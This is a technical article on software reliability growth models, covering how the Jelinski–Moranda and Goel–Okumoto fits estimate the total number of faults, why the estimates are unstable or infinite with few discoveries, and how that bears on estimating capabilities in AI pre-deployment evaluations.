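# Estimating the total number of faults from early discoveries: why the estimates are unstable, and what this means for AI capability evaluations

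## How a total is estimated from a record of discoveries

As testers run a program and repair the faults they find, new faults usually turn up more and more slowly. Software reliability growth models are statistical models that describe this slowdown with a formula. Engineers began publishing them in the early 1970s, largely for military and space software, and proposed dozens more over the next twenty years. Most of the formulas include the total number of faults as an unknown parameter, so fitting one to the faults found so far gives an estimate of the total, and therefore of how many remain.

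Finkelstein, Tucker and Veeh, in *Confidence Intervals for N in the Exponential Order Statistics Problem*, start with two examples. Testers who have found ten bugs want to know how many more there are, and a team that has removed 112 landmines from a minefield wants to know how many it missed. The count alone cannot answer either question, since a program with ten faults and a program with a thousand can both yield ten in a month. The timing of the discoveries helps. If all ten bugs were found in the first week and none in the next three, few faults of that kind probably remain, but if they were found at an even pace throughout the month, many may remain.

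A fault is a defect in the code, and a failure is what a tester or customer sees when the running program hits that defect. A discovery is the first time testing reveals a particular fault, so later failures from the same fault do not count. Wood (1996), in *Software Reliability Growth Models*, estimated that 30 to 40 per cent of the problem reports filed during testing at the computer maker Tandem were not discoveries, because they were either repeats or not faults at all.

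Effort is the amount of testing done, in hours, runs or compute, and T is the effort spent by the time of the fit. The choice of unit matters. Some of Tandem's test suites ran 100 tests in an hour while more demanding tests took 24 hours, and Wood got credible results only from processor time, not from calendar time or the number of tests. The discovery curve plots the cumulative number of discoveries against effort. Its slope at any point is the discovery rate, the number of new discoveries per unit of effort. The total is the number of faults that unlimited effort would find, which is the level at which the curve would go flat.

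The total can also be estimated without fitting a curve. Farr (1983), in *A Survey of Software Reliability Modeling and Estimation*, a review for the US Navy, describes seeding, in which someone plants known faults before testing starts. If testers find 10 of 20 planted faults along with 15 native ones, they have presumably found half of the native faults too, so the estimated total is 30 native faults. But this works only if the planted faults are as hard to find as the real ones, and Farr thought that impossible to check. Another method estimates the total from the overlap between the faults that two teams find in the same program, but few organisations can afford a second team. A growth model needs only a log of when each fault was discovered, which explains much of its appeal.

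### The Jelinski–Moranda model

In 1972, Jelinski and Moranda of McDonnell Douglas Astronautics published one of the earliest growth models, which they built for a Navy data system and parts of the Apollo software. *On the estimation of the parameters for the Littlewood model in software* (Barendregt and van Pul, 1995) describes the kind of test the model is meant for. The tester draws inputs at random, in the proportions real users would produce, and runs the program on each. When a run fails, debuggers find and fix the fault, someone logs the details, and testing continues with a new input until the set period ends.

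The model then assumes the following:

1. The program starts with N faults. N is a fixed whole number, and the tester does not know it.
2. Every fault is equally easy to find. Each has the same chance b of discovery per unit of effort.
3. Faults are independent, so finding one makes no other easier or harder to find.
4. Debuggers repair each fault the moment it appears.
5. Repairs introduce no new faults.
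6. Testing stays the same throughout. An hour near the end exercises the program in the same way as an hour at the start, and both resemble actual use.

Some of these assumptions are easier to accept than others. Farr found perfect repair hard to imagine, but pointed out that repair need not be immediate if the tester doesn't count a known fault again. New faults are a worse problem, because N is then no longer fixed. The sixth assumption rules out a program that is still growing, and Jelinski and Moranda later wrote extensions for that case. Littlewood objected to the second assumption in 1980, arguing that larger faults tend to be found earlier, and proposed a model in which the chance of discovery differs from fault to fault.

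Under these assumptions a given fault is still hidden after effort t with probability e^(−bt). When testers have made i − 1 discoveries, N − i + 1 faults remain, each with the same chance b of turning up, so the discovery rate is

b(N − i + 1).

The discovery rate stays level between discoveries and drops by b at each one. For a program with N = 12 faults and b = 0.02 per hour, the rate starts at 0.24 per hour, so the average wait for the first discovery is about four hours. After ten discoveries, two faults remain, the rate is 0.04 per hour, and the average wait for the next discovery is 25 hours. The last fault then takes another 50 hours on average.

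### The Goel–Okumoto model

Goel and Okumoto (1979), in *Time-Dependent Error-Detection Rate Model for Software Reliability and Other Performance Measures*, replaced this staircase with a smooth curve. Their model is a Poisson process, the standard description of events that occur at random at a known rate, with a rate that falls as effort accumulates. It keeps the assumptions of equal detectability and constant testing. It also assumes that the numbers of discoveries in separate stretches of effort are independent, and that the expected number in a short stretch is proportional to the expected number of faults still undetected.

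Write m(t) for the expected number of discoveries by effort t, and a for the value that m(t) approaches as effort grows without limit. The last assumption then becomes a differential equation, m′(t) = b(a − m(t)). Since nothing has turned up before testing begins, m(0) = 0, and the solution is

m(t) = a(1 − e^(−bt)).

Its slope is the discovery rate, ab·e^(−bt).

Here a is the total number of faults, and b sets how fast testing finds them. The discovery rate starts at ab and halves with every ln 2/b of further effort, which is roughly 35 hours if b is 0.02 per hour. The fraction of faults found by effort T is 1 − e^(−bT).

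Descriptions of the model differ on how it treats repair. Barendregt and van Pul list it among the models in which debuggers fix each fault as soon as it is found. Geurts, Hasselaar and Verhagen, in *Large sample theory for statistical inference in several software reliability models*, interpret it as allowing a fault to stay in the program after it is found and cause more failures, which would explain why the rate in the formula never reaches zero. The difference matters little for estimating the total, provided that the tester records only the first discovery of each fault.

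### A fixed number and an expected number

The two models have expected curves of the same form but assume different processes behind them. The Jelinski–Moranda curve is N(1 − e^(−bt)), and the other model has a in place of N. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (Pai, 2002) calls the models mathematically equivalent, which is true only of the expected curves.

In the Jelinski–Moranda model, the program holds exactly N faults, so a lucky run of early discoveries leaves fewer to find and lowers the rate of later discoveries. In the Goel–Okumoto model, a is the average number of faults that unlimited testing would find over imaginary repetitions, and the actual number varies around it with a standard deviation of √a. If a is 100, a final count of 90 or 110 would be unsurprising. The discovery rate in this model doesn't depend on earlier luck, so at 50 hours it is the same whether testers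 have found three faults or thirty. Treating N as a random draw from a Poisson distribution with mean a turns the first model into the second.

Geurts and colleagues showed that, when faults are numerous, the extra randomness in the Goel–Okumoto model gives its estimate of the total a larger variance than the Jelinski–Moranda estimate. They considered Jelinski–Moranda much more realistic and suggested treating Goel–Okumoto as an approximation that is easier to analyse. Wood tried nine models on Tandem's data and preferred Goel–Okumoto's simple exponential curve because of its results.

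### Fitting by maximum likelihood

N, a and b can't be read directly from the log. The usual way to estimate them is maximum likelihood, which means choosing the combination of values that would have made the testers' actual record most probable. The probability of that record under a given combination is called the combination's likelihood. It measures how well the values account for the data, not how probable it is that the values are true.

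Suppose testing up to effort T gives n discoveries, at efforts t1 to tn. In the Goel–Okumoto model each discovery contributes the discovery rate at the effort where it came, ab·e^(−bt). The stretches with no discovery matter as well, and together they contribute e raised to minus the expected number of discoveries by T. Multiplying all this gives

L(a, b) = (ab)^n · e^(−b(t1 + … + tn)) · e^(−a(1 − e^(−bT))).

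The Jelinski–Moranda likelihood has a different shape, because the N − n faults not yet found each contribute e^(−bT), the probability of having stayed hidden throughout:

L(N, b) = N!/(N − n)! · b^n · e^(−b(t1 + … + tn + (N − n)T)).

The fraction in front counts the ways in which n of the N faults could have filled the n places in the log.

Setting the slopes of the Goel–Okumoto likelihood to zero yields two equations. The first is a = n/(1 − e^(−bT)), which is common sense: divide the number found by the fraction found. The second fixes b through the average effort at which the discoveries came:

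(t1 + … + tn)/n = 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1).

The right-hand side is the average effort at which a fault would turn up, given that it turns up before T. The fit therefore uses only the number of discoveries in the log, how early they came on average, and when testing stopped. Finkelstein and colleagues note that, similarly, the number of discoveries and the sum of their times in the Jelinski–Moranda model contain all the information in the data about N and b.

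As an invented example for the ten-fault question, suppose testing lasts 100 hours and finds faults at hours 3, 8, 14, 19, 26, 33, 41, 52, 67 and 87. Seven discoveries fall in the first half and three in the second, and the average discovery time is 35 hours. The second equation gives b ≈ 0.019 per hour, so testing has found about 85 per cent of the faults, and the estimated total, a, is about 11.7. By this estimate, slightly fewer than two faults remain.

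The Jelinski–Moranda fit to the same log gives N = 10, the number already found, so anyone who reads only the best estimate will conclude that no faults remain. But N = 11 fits almost as well, with a likelihood 0.89 times as high. Farr relays a warning from Forman and Singpurwalla that when the late gaps between discoveries are long, the estimate tends to be close to the number already found, even when the real N is much larger.

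The estimate also depends heavily on the average discovery time. If the ten discoveries had come at hour 45 on average instead of hour 35, the Goel–Okumoto total would be 22. For some logs, no finite total maximises the likelihood.

### What testers want the total for

Wood explains how Tandem used the estimated total. Subtracting the discoveries made so far gives the number of faults remaining, which helps a company judge whether the code is ready to ship and, if not, how much more testing it needs. This number also indicates how many failures customers will run into, and so how many support staff the company needs and what they will cost.

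The discovery rate is easier to measure than the number of remaining faults, but Wood objected that hours of testing do not convert to hours of customer use at any known ratio. A low rate in the laboratory is therefore weak evidence about the rate in the field, whereas the number of remaining faults at least limits how many *different* failures customers can meet. This argument is sound, provided that someone can estimate that number reliably.

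Cost calculations use the fitted model more directly. Farr sets out a rule by Okumoto and Goel for choosing the moment of release. Let c1 be the cost of repairing a fault during testing, c2 the higher cost of repairing it after release, and c3 the cost of one more unit of testing. Each discovery before release saves c2 − c1, so testing pays for itself as long as the discovery rate times that saving exceeds c3. The best moment to stop is the effort T at which

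ab·e^(−bT) = c3/(c2 − c1).

In the invented log, the fitted discovery rate after 100 hours is about 0.033 faults per hour. If an hour of testing costs 100 dollars and a fault in the field costs 5,000 dollars more than one caught in time, testing should continue until the rate falls to 0.02 faults per hour, which takes about 27 more hours. This stopping rule uses only the discovery rate, but a manager also needs the total to predict how long the remaining testing will take or how much the faults left behind will cost.

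Developers of AI models face a version of the ten-fault question. In a pre-deployment evaluation, the developer or an outside body tests a model before release. Much of the work is elicitation, which means getting the model to show what it can do through prompting, tools, scaffolding (software that lets the model work in many steps) or further training. A discovery in this setting is the first time testing reveals a particular capability. After a handful of discoveries, whoever has to decide on release wants to know how many more would appear with further effort.

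## When the fit gives no finite total

Suppose testing finds five faults, at hours 12, 30, 47, 63 and 88. A Goel–Okumoto model fitted just after the fifth discovery gives no finite estimate of the total number of faults. If there are no more discoveries, refitting the model gives an estimate of about 23 at hour 100 and about 7 at hour 120. If a sixth discovery then comes at hour 121, the estimate jumps to about 185.

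These figures all follow correctly from the maximum-likelihood equations. For this model, whether the estimated total is finite depends only on the average discovery time as a share of the testing done so far.

### The condition for the Goel–Okumoto model

The maximum-likelihood value of b is the one that makes the mean discovery time equal to 1/b − T/(e^(bT) − 1). Dividing both sides by T and writing x for bT gives

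(mean discovery time)/T = 1/x − 1/(e^x − 1),

and the total, the number found divided by the fraction found, is n/(1 − e^(−x)).

The discovery rate at the start of testing is e^x times the rate at T, so x measures how far the rate has fallen. The right-hand side is 0.19 when x is 5, 0.34 when x is 2, 0.42 when x is 1 and 0.49 when x is 0.1. It approaches one half as x shrinks towards zero, but never reaches it. The equation therefore has exactly one positive solution if the mean discovery time is earlier than T/2. If the mean is T/2 or later, there is no positive solution and the total has no finite estimate.

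Discoveries that arrive at a constant rate are spread evenly over the test, so their times average about T/2, the halfway point. If the rate falls, more of them come early and the average is earlier. The condition therefore requires only that discoveries slowed by this one measure, even slightly.

In the example, the mean discovery time is 48 hours. At hour 88 the halfway point is hour 44, so the condition fails. The likelihood has no peak and keeps rising as a grows and b shrinks, while their product, the initial discovery rate, approaches n/T, here 5/88 or about 0.057 per hour. A constant discovery rate then fits the log best, which implies an unlimited number of faults.

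Software does not always report clearly that the fit has no finite total. A solver that allows negative values of b will find x = −0.55 at hour 88 and return a total of about −7. Littlewood and Sofer, in *A Bayesian Modification to the Jelinski-Moranda Software Reliability Growth Model*, similarly warn that users of the Jelinski–Moranda model can easily mistake an infinite estimate for a failure of the numerical routine to converge.

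Totals just on the finite side of the boundary are hardly more useful. Let d be the amount by which (mean discovery time)/T falls short of one half. When d is small, x is close to 12d, and the total is roughly

n/(12d) + n/2.

At hour 100 the ratio is 0.48, so d is 0.02 and the formula gives an estimated total of 23. Because the formula divides by d, small changes in the logged discovery times can change the estimate a lot. If the fifth discovery had come at hour 93 instead of hour 88, the estimated total would be about 44. At hour 97 it would be about 211, and at hour 98 there would be no finite estimate.

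Many test teams record only how many faults they found in each week or build, and this rounding of the discovery times can also change the estimate. If the periods are equal in length, the condition for a finite total stays the same, with each discovery treated as if it happened in the middle of its period. If the testers in the example had logged only the counts for four 25-hour periods (one, two, one and one), the estimated total at hour 100 would be 18 instead of 23.

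The same problem arises outside software. The equation for b is also used to fit an exponential distribution cut off at T. *Parameter Estimation Based on Grouped or Continuous Data for Truncated Exponential Distributions* covers cases where no estimate exists for that distribution, using industrial products whose failures are found only at fixed inspections. Jean (1998), in *Inference in nonhomogeneous Poisson process models, with applications to software reliability*, studied when the total is finite for a wider family of Poisson models, with both exact times and grouped counts.

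### Quiet hours and new discoveries

In the example, the testers find nothing between hour 100 and hour 120, yet the Goel–Okumoto estimate of the total drops from 23 to 7. The mean discovery time is still 48 hours, but T has grown, so the ratio of the mean to T has fallen from 0.48 to 0.40. The estimate is finite once T exceeds twice the mean, which for these five discoveries happens after hour 96. Any log will therefore give a finite total if testing continues long enough without a new discovery.

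A new discovery has the opposite and much larger effect, because it enters the log at the latest possible time, T. The discovery at hour 121 raises the mean from 48 hours to just over 60, while T/2 is 60.5, so the condition holds by a third of an hour. If the discovery had come at hour 120, the mean would have been exactly T/2, and the fit would have given no finite total.

The table follows the log through these events. The Jelinski–Moranda totals in the last column behave differently, for reasons given below.

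| Hour of the fit | Discoveries so far | Mean discovery time / T | Goel–Okumoto total | Jelinski–Moranda total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 5 | 0.55 | none | 10 |
| 100 | 5 | 0.48 | 23 | 6 |
| 120 | 5 | 0.40 | 7 | 5 |
| 121 | 6 | 0.497 | 185 | 9 |
| 140 | 6 | 0.43 | 10 | 6 |

With few discoveries, the estimated total depends a good deal on whether someone runs the fit just before or just after a discovery. The evidence changed much less than the totals did. The discovery rate rose from 0.042 per hour (five discoveries in 120 hours) to 0.050 per hour (six in 121 hours).

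Very long testing resolves this problem for both models. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that the Jelinski–Moranda estimate reaches the true N if testing goes on long enough. *On the Maximum Likelihood Estimates for the Goel-Okumoto Software Reliability Model* (2001) shows that the Goel–Okumoto estimates, by contrast, do not converge on the true parameters even as the test period grows without limit. This is because a is an average, while endless testing brings its estimate to the actual number of faults in the program being tested. For most practical purposes, the tester wants that number anyway.

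### The conditions for the Jelinski–Moranda model

N is a whole number, so the fit can proceed by trying one value after another. Write S for the sum of the discovery times. For any given N, the best value of b is n/((N − n)T + S), the number of discoveries divided by the total time that all N faults spent undetected. Finkelstein and colleagues substitute this into the likelihood and divide the result for N + 1 by the result for N:

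ρ(N) = (N + 1)/(N − n + 1) × [((N − n)T + S)/((N − n + 1)T + S)]^n.

If the ratio is above 1, one more fault improves the fit. They show that once the ratio drops below 1 it stays there, so the tester can start at N = n, add faults one at a time, and stop at the first N where the ratio is below 1. In the example at hour 100, S is 240. Going from five faults to six multiplies the likelihood by 1.05, and going from six to seven multiplies it by 0.96, so the estimate is six.

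For some logs the ratio never drops below 1, and then each extra fault improves the fit for ever. Finkelstein and colleagues prove that for testing up to a fixed T this happens exactly when

S ≥ T(n + 1)/2.

Jelinski–Moranda therefore gives a finite estimate only if the mean discovery time is below T(n + 1)/(2n). With five discoveries, this limit is 0.6T. It is looser than the Goel–Okumoto limit of 0.5T, which is why Jelinski–Moranda gives a finite total at hour 88. With 50 discoveries, the limit is 0.51T, close to the Goel–Okumoto limit.

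A model that assumes a fixed number of faults, N, can give a finite total even when the discovery times show no slowdown. The number of faults found by time T varies less when N is fixed than when it is random. A small N can therefore make the observed count more probable than a Poisson process with the same average would, and this sometimes outweighs the lack of a slowdown.

Testers do not always stop at a time fixed in advance. They may stop, or at least run the fit, at the moment of the nth discovery. Littlewood and Verrall (1981), in *Likelihood Function of a Debugging Model for Computer Software Reliability*, found the condition for this case. It uses the gaps between discoveries. If g1 is the time to the first discovery, g2 the time from there to the next, and so on, the estimate of N is finite only if

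(0·g1 + 1·g2 + … + (n − 1)·gn)/(g1 + … + gn) > (n − 1)/2.

The left-hand side is a weighted average of the numbers 0 to n − 1, with the gaps as weights. If all the gaps were equal, it would be (n − 1)/2. It is larger when the longer gaps tend to come late.

Littlewood and Sofer restate the condition in a more familiar form. They use the least-squares regression line, the straight line that best fits the gaps plotted against their positions in the log. The estimate is finite if the line slopes upwards and infinite if it is flat or slopes downwards. In the example, the gaps up to the sixth discovery are 12, 18, 17, 16, 25 and 33 hours. The line rises by about 3.6 hours per discovery, so the estimate is finite, and the ratio method gives 9.

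The regression condition is the same inequality as the condition for a fixed T, with T set to the time of the last discovery. This is because summing the discovery times and summing the weighted gaps both add up the same hours. The condition requires the average time of the discoveries before the last one to be less than half the time of the last one. In the example, the first five discoveries average 48 hours, which is less than half of 121 (60.5), so the condition is met.

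Littlewood and Sofer also use a plot to explain why N is so hard to estimate. The discovery rate drops by b at each discovery, so plotting it against the number of faults already found gives a straight line that starts at height Nb and meets the horizontal axis at N. Until testing is nearly complete, all the data lie towards the left of the plot. They determine the starting height fairly well, but the line may meet the axis far to the right, so a small error in the slope can move the estimate of N a long way. If the fitted line is flat, it never meets the axis, and the fit gives no finite N.

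### How often a finite total is missing

Littlewood and Verrall thought that many of the nonsensical results users had obtained from the Jelinski–Moranda model came from fitting it to logs in which reliability was getting worse. They advised users to check the condition before fitting anything. Abdel-Ghaly (1986), in *Analysis of Predictive Quality of Software Reliability Models*, repeated the advice and worked out a corresponding condition for logs that record only the number of failures in each test period. When a log fails the test, he wrote, the model can at best indicate that the repairs have had no effect.

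The check is quick and worth making, but failing it is weak evidence of a problem with the program or its repairs. Littlewood and Sofer point out that data simulated from the Jelinski–Moranda model itself, with a finite N and perfect repairs, will sometimes show no reliability growth by this condition.

Spreij (1985), in *Parameter Estimation for a Specific Software Reliability Model*, calculated how often the fit gives no finite total. For fits made at the nth discovery, he derived the exact distribution of the weighted average in the Littlewood–Verrall condition. Early in the testing of a large system, when n is small compared with N, the estimate is infinite in half of cases.

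When only a tiny share of the faults has been found, the discovery rate has barely changed, so the earlier discoveries are scattered evenly over the time up to the last one. Their average time is as likely to fall in the second half of that period as in the first. The tester therefore has an even chance of getting a finite total, and a larger n does not improve the odds as long as it remains a negligible part of N.

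The chance of a finite estimate rises only slowly as testers find a larger share of the faults. When a program has ten faults and the fit is made at the fifth discovery, Spreij's formula gives an infinite estimate about 36 per cent of the time. He also fitted the model to a real log from the Dutch aerospace laboratory, and many of the upper limits he calculated for N were infinite.

For the Goel–Okumoto model and testing up to a fixed T, the chance follows from the condition on the mean. Given that n discoveries fell before T, their times behave like n independent draws from an exponential distribution cut off at T. The average of the draws is close to normally distributed, which makes it easy to work out how often it lands beyond T/2. With five discoveries, the results are as follows:

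| Fraction of faults really found | Chance of no finite total |
|---|---|
| 39% | 37% |
| 63% | 26% |
| 86% | 9% |

Even a tester who has found nearly two thirds of the faults has about a one in four chance of getting no finite total. More discoveries lower this chance if the fraction found stays the same. With 63 per cent of the faults found, it falls to about 10 per cent at 20 discoveries and 2 per cent at 50. With 39 per cent found, it is still 15 per cent at 50 discoveries. This agrees with a theorem that Geurts and colleagues proved for both models. If the test period stays fixed, the probability of a finite estimate approaches 1 as the number of faults grows. The theorem is reassuring for a large program with hundreds of known faults, but it is of little use to a tester who has found only five.

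When T is fixed, the Jelinski–Moranda model gives infinite estimates less often because its limit is looser. With five discoveries from a practically endless supply of faults, the chance is 22.5 per cent instead of 50. But many of the logs that give a finite estimate give an extremely low one, at or near the number of faults already found.

### When the estimate equals the number already found

In the table, the Jelinski–Moranda estimate of total faults at hour 120 is 5. Testers have found five by then, so the estimate implies that none remain, but they find a sixth an hour later.

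The ratio formula shows when this happens. The estimate equals n when even the step from n faults to n + 1 fails to improve the fit, that is, when ρ(n) is below 1. After rearranging, this means

(mean discovery time)/T < 1/(n((n + 1)^(1/n) − 1)).

With five discoveries, the right-hand side is 0.464. An infinite estimate requires a ratio of 0.6 or more, so only logs with a ratio between 0.464 and 0.6 produce a finite estimate above the number already found. The average of a few discovery times can easily fall outside this narrow range. In the example, the estimate is 6 at hour 100 and drops to 5 before hour 104, when the Goel–Okumoto total for the same log is still between 13 and 14.

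The rule gives absurd estimates for smaller logs. Finkelstein and colleagues show that the estimate equals n whenever the discovery times add up to T or less. A single discovery during a test of fixed length always meets this condition, however late it comes, so the estimated total after one discovery is one. After no discoveries, it is zero.

The estimate can wrongly imply that no faults remain. This error is least likely when the supply of faults is practically endless and the discovery rate has not fallen at all. Five discovery times are then scattered evenly over the test, and in 39 per cent of cases their average lies below 0.464T, which gives an estimate of exactly five. An endless supply of faults therefore yields an estimate of five more often than an infinite one. If the program has ten faults and testers have found five, the normal approximation gives an estimate of five about 57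 per cent of the time and an infinite one about 11 per cent of the time.

Because the model assumes a fixed number of faults, the count is less variable, which favours small values of N. As a result, some logs that would otherwise give an infinite total give a finite one, while for others the estimate falls to n.

In real logs, the effect can persist over many failures. John Musa of Bell Labs published a collection of failure data from software projects, and Littlewood and Sofer refitted several of these logs after each failure. In the System 3 log, every estimate from the 25th failure to the 38th equalled the number of failures seen so far. Each of these fits implied that no faults remained, and each later failure contradicted the previous fit. More often, Littlewood and Sofer found that the estimate was slightly above n, so it rose gradually as more failures occurred.

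Forman and Singpurwalla had concluded that the estimates can be trusted only near the end of debugging, when nearly all the faults have been removed. Littlewood and Sofer agreed, but thought the conclusion useless because a tester cannot know that the end is near. An estimate equal to n doesn't show that it is, because such estimates occur at every stage.

Joe and Reid (1985), in *On the Software Reliability Models of Jelinski-Moranda and Littlewood*, thought a better estimator could help at least somewhat. They reformulated the model in terms of the discovery times instead of the gaps between them. The log then consists of the earliest n values in a random sample of unknown size N, and the task is to estimate N. They discussed an improved alternative to maximum likelihood.

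Littlewood and Sofer's Bayesian method describes the program by its initial discovery rate and the drop in that rate at each repair. Both quantities get a prior distribution, which expresses what the analyst believes before seeing the data. The method then gives a probability that the program is now free of faults. For System 3, in the stretch where maximum likelihood estimated that no faults remained, this probability was appreciable but well short of certainty. Reliability predictions improved on every log they tried, although most were still too optimistic.

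A probability of this kind is easier to defend than a flat zero, but it cannot supply information that the log lacks. *Estimating the number of faults in a software program* (1987), a short memorandum, compared maximum likelihood, a simple Bayesian estimator and a jackknife, which reduces bias by re-estimating the total with parts of the data left out. It found problems with all three. It concluded that either nobody had yet found the proper method, or failure and bias are inherent in the exponential model. It favoured the second explanation but acknowledged that there was no proof.

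## How far the discovery rate must fall before the total settles

In the Goel–Okumoto model, the discovery rate falls in proportion to the faults found, so when testers have found 63 per cent of the faults, the rate has fallen by 63 per cent. How far it must fall before the estimated total settles depends on the number of discoveries. With about 330 discoveries, the standard error of the total (roughly the error to expect from chance alone) is down to 20 per cent once the rate has halved. With 34 discoveries, the rate has to fall by 86 per cent for the same precision.

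### Why the initial rate is easier to estimate than the total

The invented log has ten faults, found over 100 hours with an average discovery time of 35 hours, and gives a best estimate of 11.7 faults in total. Many other pairs of a and b also predict ten discoveries in 100 hours. The table compares three of them with the best fit.

| Total a | b per hour | Initial rate ab, per hour | Discoveries expected by hour 50 | Likelihood relative to the best fit |
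|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11.7 | 0.0191 | 0.22 | 7.2 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.0069 | 0.14 | 5.9 | 0.58 |
| 40 | 0.0029 | 0.12 | 5.4 | 0.37 |
| 100 | 0.0011 | 0.11 | 5.1 | 0.29 |

From the first row to the last, the total grows more than eightfold while the initial rate only halves. The testers found seven faults in the first 50 hours. They would expect to find about seven if the program had 12 faults and about five if it had 100, so the two totals differ by only about two early discoveries. Chance easily produces a difference of that size, because if ten discoveries fall at random over 100 hours, the number in the first half has a standard deviation of 1.6.

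The reason lies in the shape of the curve. While bt is small, a(1 − e^(−bt)) is close to

abt − ab²t²/2.

The first term is a straight line with slope ab, the initial rate, and the second term bends the curve. Doubling a and halving b leaves the first term unchanged and halves the second, so only the bend can separate a from b. Early data show the slope well but the bend badly.

The Jelinski–Moranda model, in which the rate drops by b at each discovery, has the same difficulty. Starting from 0.20 per hour, the rate reaches zero after 20 faults if b is 0.010 and after 40 if b is 0.005. After five discoveries, the two rates are 0.150 and 0.175 per hour, a difference of only one discovery every 40 hours. On Littlewood and Sofer's plot, this corresponds to a small error in the slope that moves the far end of the line a long way.

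Seven weeks into testing one release at Tandem, with 48 faults found, Wood fitted the model twice to the same data. The estimated total was 5,000 with effort measured in hours and 400 with effort measured as a percentage of the planned hours. The right value was about 100. A change of units cannot alter the best-fitting total, so the gap between the estimates came from the numerical search. When many pairs of parameter values fit almost equally well, a solver can stop at very different totals.

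### How many discoveries a given accuracy takes

The usual way to get a standard error is to measure how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. *Monitoring Software Reliability using Statistical Process control* (2011) describes how to do this for a growth model with parameters a and b by collecting the second derivatives in an information matrix and inverting it to get approximate variances. A flat peak gives large variances. A shorter argument gives the same result for the Goel–Okumoto total.

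1. Write x for bT, as before. The model predicts the mean discovery time as a share of T, and this prediction falls by about v for each unit that x rises, where v = 1/x² − e^x/(e^x − 1)². The same v is also the variance of a single discovery time, measured as a share of T.
2. The mean of n discovery times has variance v/n. Dividing by the square of the slope, v², gives the estimate of x a variance of 1/(nv).
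3. The estimated total is n/(1 − e^(−x)). A small error in x changes it, as a proportion, by that error divided by e^x − 1. The count n is also random and adds 1/n to the relative variance.

Adding the two parts gives

relative standard error of a ≈ √{[1 + 1/((e^x − 1)²v)]/n}.

The next table applies the formula with x equal to 0.5, 1, 2 and 3. The second column gives the number of discoveries needed for a standard error of 20 per cent, and the third gives the total number of faults a program must have to yield that many discoveries by that value of x.

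| Fraction found, equal to the fall in the rate | Discoveries needed for a 20% error | Total this requires | Error if the total is 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 39% | 750 | 1,900 | 87% |
| 63% | 130 | 210 | 29% |
| 86% | 34 | 39 | 13% |
| 95% | 26 | 28 | 11% |

Testing a program with 500 faults can never produce an estimate this accurate when 39 per cent have been found, because the program has too few faults. More testing would find more of them, but the program would then be past the 39 per cent stage. Abdel-Ghaly similarly pointed out that the standard large-sample theory of maximum likelihood fails for many growth models because the number of faults limits the sample size.

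The last column follows a single program through testing. Doubling the effort raises the share of faults found from 39 to 63 per cent and cuts the standard error of the estimated total to a third. Early in testing, that error is roughly 3.5/(x√n), and doubling the effort doubles x and nearly doubles n. The standard error of the initial rate at that stage is only about 2/√n, however small x is. With 50 discoveries and 39 per cent of faults found, the standard errors are 27 per cent for the initial rate and 77 per cent for the total.

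Late in testing, most of the remaining error comes from the 1 inside the brackets, which stays the same however many faults have been found. It is there because a is an average over imaginary repetitions, and a count of 25 fixes an average only to within about 20 per cent. Even a tester who has found everything therefore needs 25 discoveries for a 20 per cent error. A tester who wants the actual number of faults, N, can replace the 1 with e^(−x). The requirement then hardly changes at 39 per cent found (about 740 discoveries), but at 86 per cent it drops from 34 to 12. At 95 per cent it would be three, which is far too few for a large-sample formula to be meaningful.

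Even an accurate estimate of the total can leave the number of *remaining* faults uncertain. If the 34 faults discovered are 86 per cent of the total, about five remain, with a standard error of about four. A manager who plans customer support around the remaining faults therefore needs more data than the table suggests.

The formula understates the uncertainty when counts are small. It treats errors as equally likely in both directions, but an estimate from a small log can exceed the true total by any amount, or have no finite value, and can never fall below the number of faults already found. The formula also assumes that the model is correct.

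### Testing for a clear decline

A fitted Goel–Okumoto curve always levels off because its formula allows no other shape, so the leveling is not evidence that discoveries have slowed. Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, gives an example with a different growth model, fitted to 14 days of failures from an IBM program. The fitted failure rate rises throughout the 14 days. When Huynh extends the same curve to 21 days, the rate starts to fall at about day 14.6. The calculation is correct, but the data end before the fall begins, so no observation supports it. Huynh argues that any claim about the shape of the true curve needs separate statistical evidence, and even that can be weak. In 200 simulated histories designed to be difficult, one procedure for inferring the number of bends in the true curve gave a definite answer 22 times, and 11 of those answers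 were wrong.

For a falling discovery rate, a trend test can supply such evidence. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) warns that growth models may not give reasonable results when the data show no such trend. The Laplace test compares the mean discovery time with the halfway point of testing. At a constant rate, the mean of n discovery times varies around T/2 with a standard deviation of T/√(12n), so the test statistic is

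U = (mean discovery time − T/2) / (T/√(12n)).

A negative U means that discoveries came earlier than expected under a constant rate. ReliaSoft's *Hypothesis Tests*, a page in a software vendor's reference manual, treats the statistic as approximately standard normal and uses 1.645 as the critical value. Here, a decline counts as clear when U is below −1.645, which happens about 5 per cent of the time when the rate is constant. A tester who runs the test at the moment of a discovery has to leave that discovery out, since its time is T by definition.

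The Goel–Okumoto model gives a finite total whenever the mean discovery time is below T/2, which makes U negative. This is a much weaker condition than a clear decline, and a constant discovery rate meets it half the time. In the five-fault example, U is −0.15 at hour 100, and the fit gives a total of 23. The testers would have to find nothing more until hour 167 for the decline to become clear, and the estimated total would then be 5.3. The ten-fault log has U = −1.643, which narrowly misses the threshold for a clear decline.

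Gaudoin (1992), in *Optimal properties of the Laplace trend test for soft-reliability models*, proved that the test has excellent optimality properties for several growth models, particularly those based on Poisson processes. This makes sense for the Goel–Okumoto model, because the fit and the test both depend on the mean discovery time. Gaudoin's main reservation was that nobody can calculate the test's exact significance level or its power (the chance that it detects a real decline). When testing runs to a fixed time T, though, the problem with the significance level matters little. At a constant rate, the discovery times are independent and uniformly distributed, so the exact distribution of their mean is known. With five discoveries, the exact threshold for the mean is 0.287T, and the normal approximation gives 0.288T.

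The fit and the test use the same mean discovery time, so each test threshold corresponds to an estimated fraction of faults found. Setting U to −1.645 gives a mean of T(0.5 − 0.475/√n). Solving the Goel–Okumoto equation with that mean gives the figures below, and the error formula gives the last column.

| Discoveries | Mean discovery time at the threshold | Estimated fraction found | Estimated total | Standard error of the total |
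|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.288T | 94% | 5.3 | 46% |
| 10 | 0.350T | 85% | 11.7 | 38% |
| 20 | 0.394T | 73% | 27 | 37% |
| 50 | 0.433T | 56% | 90 | 42% |
| 100 | 0.453T | 44% | 230 | 46% |

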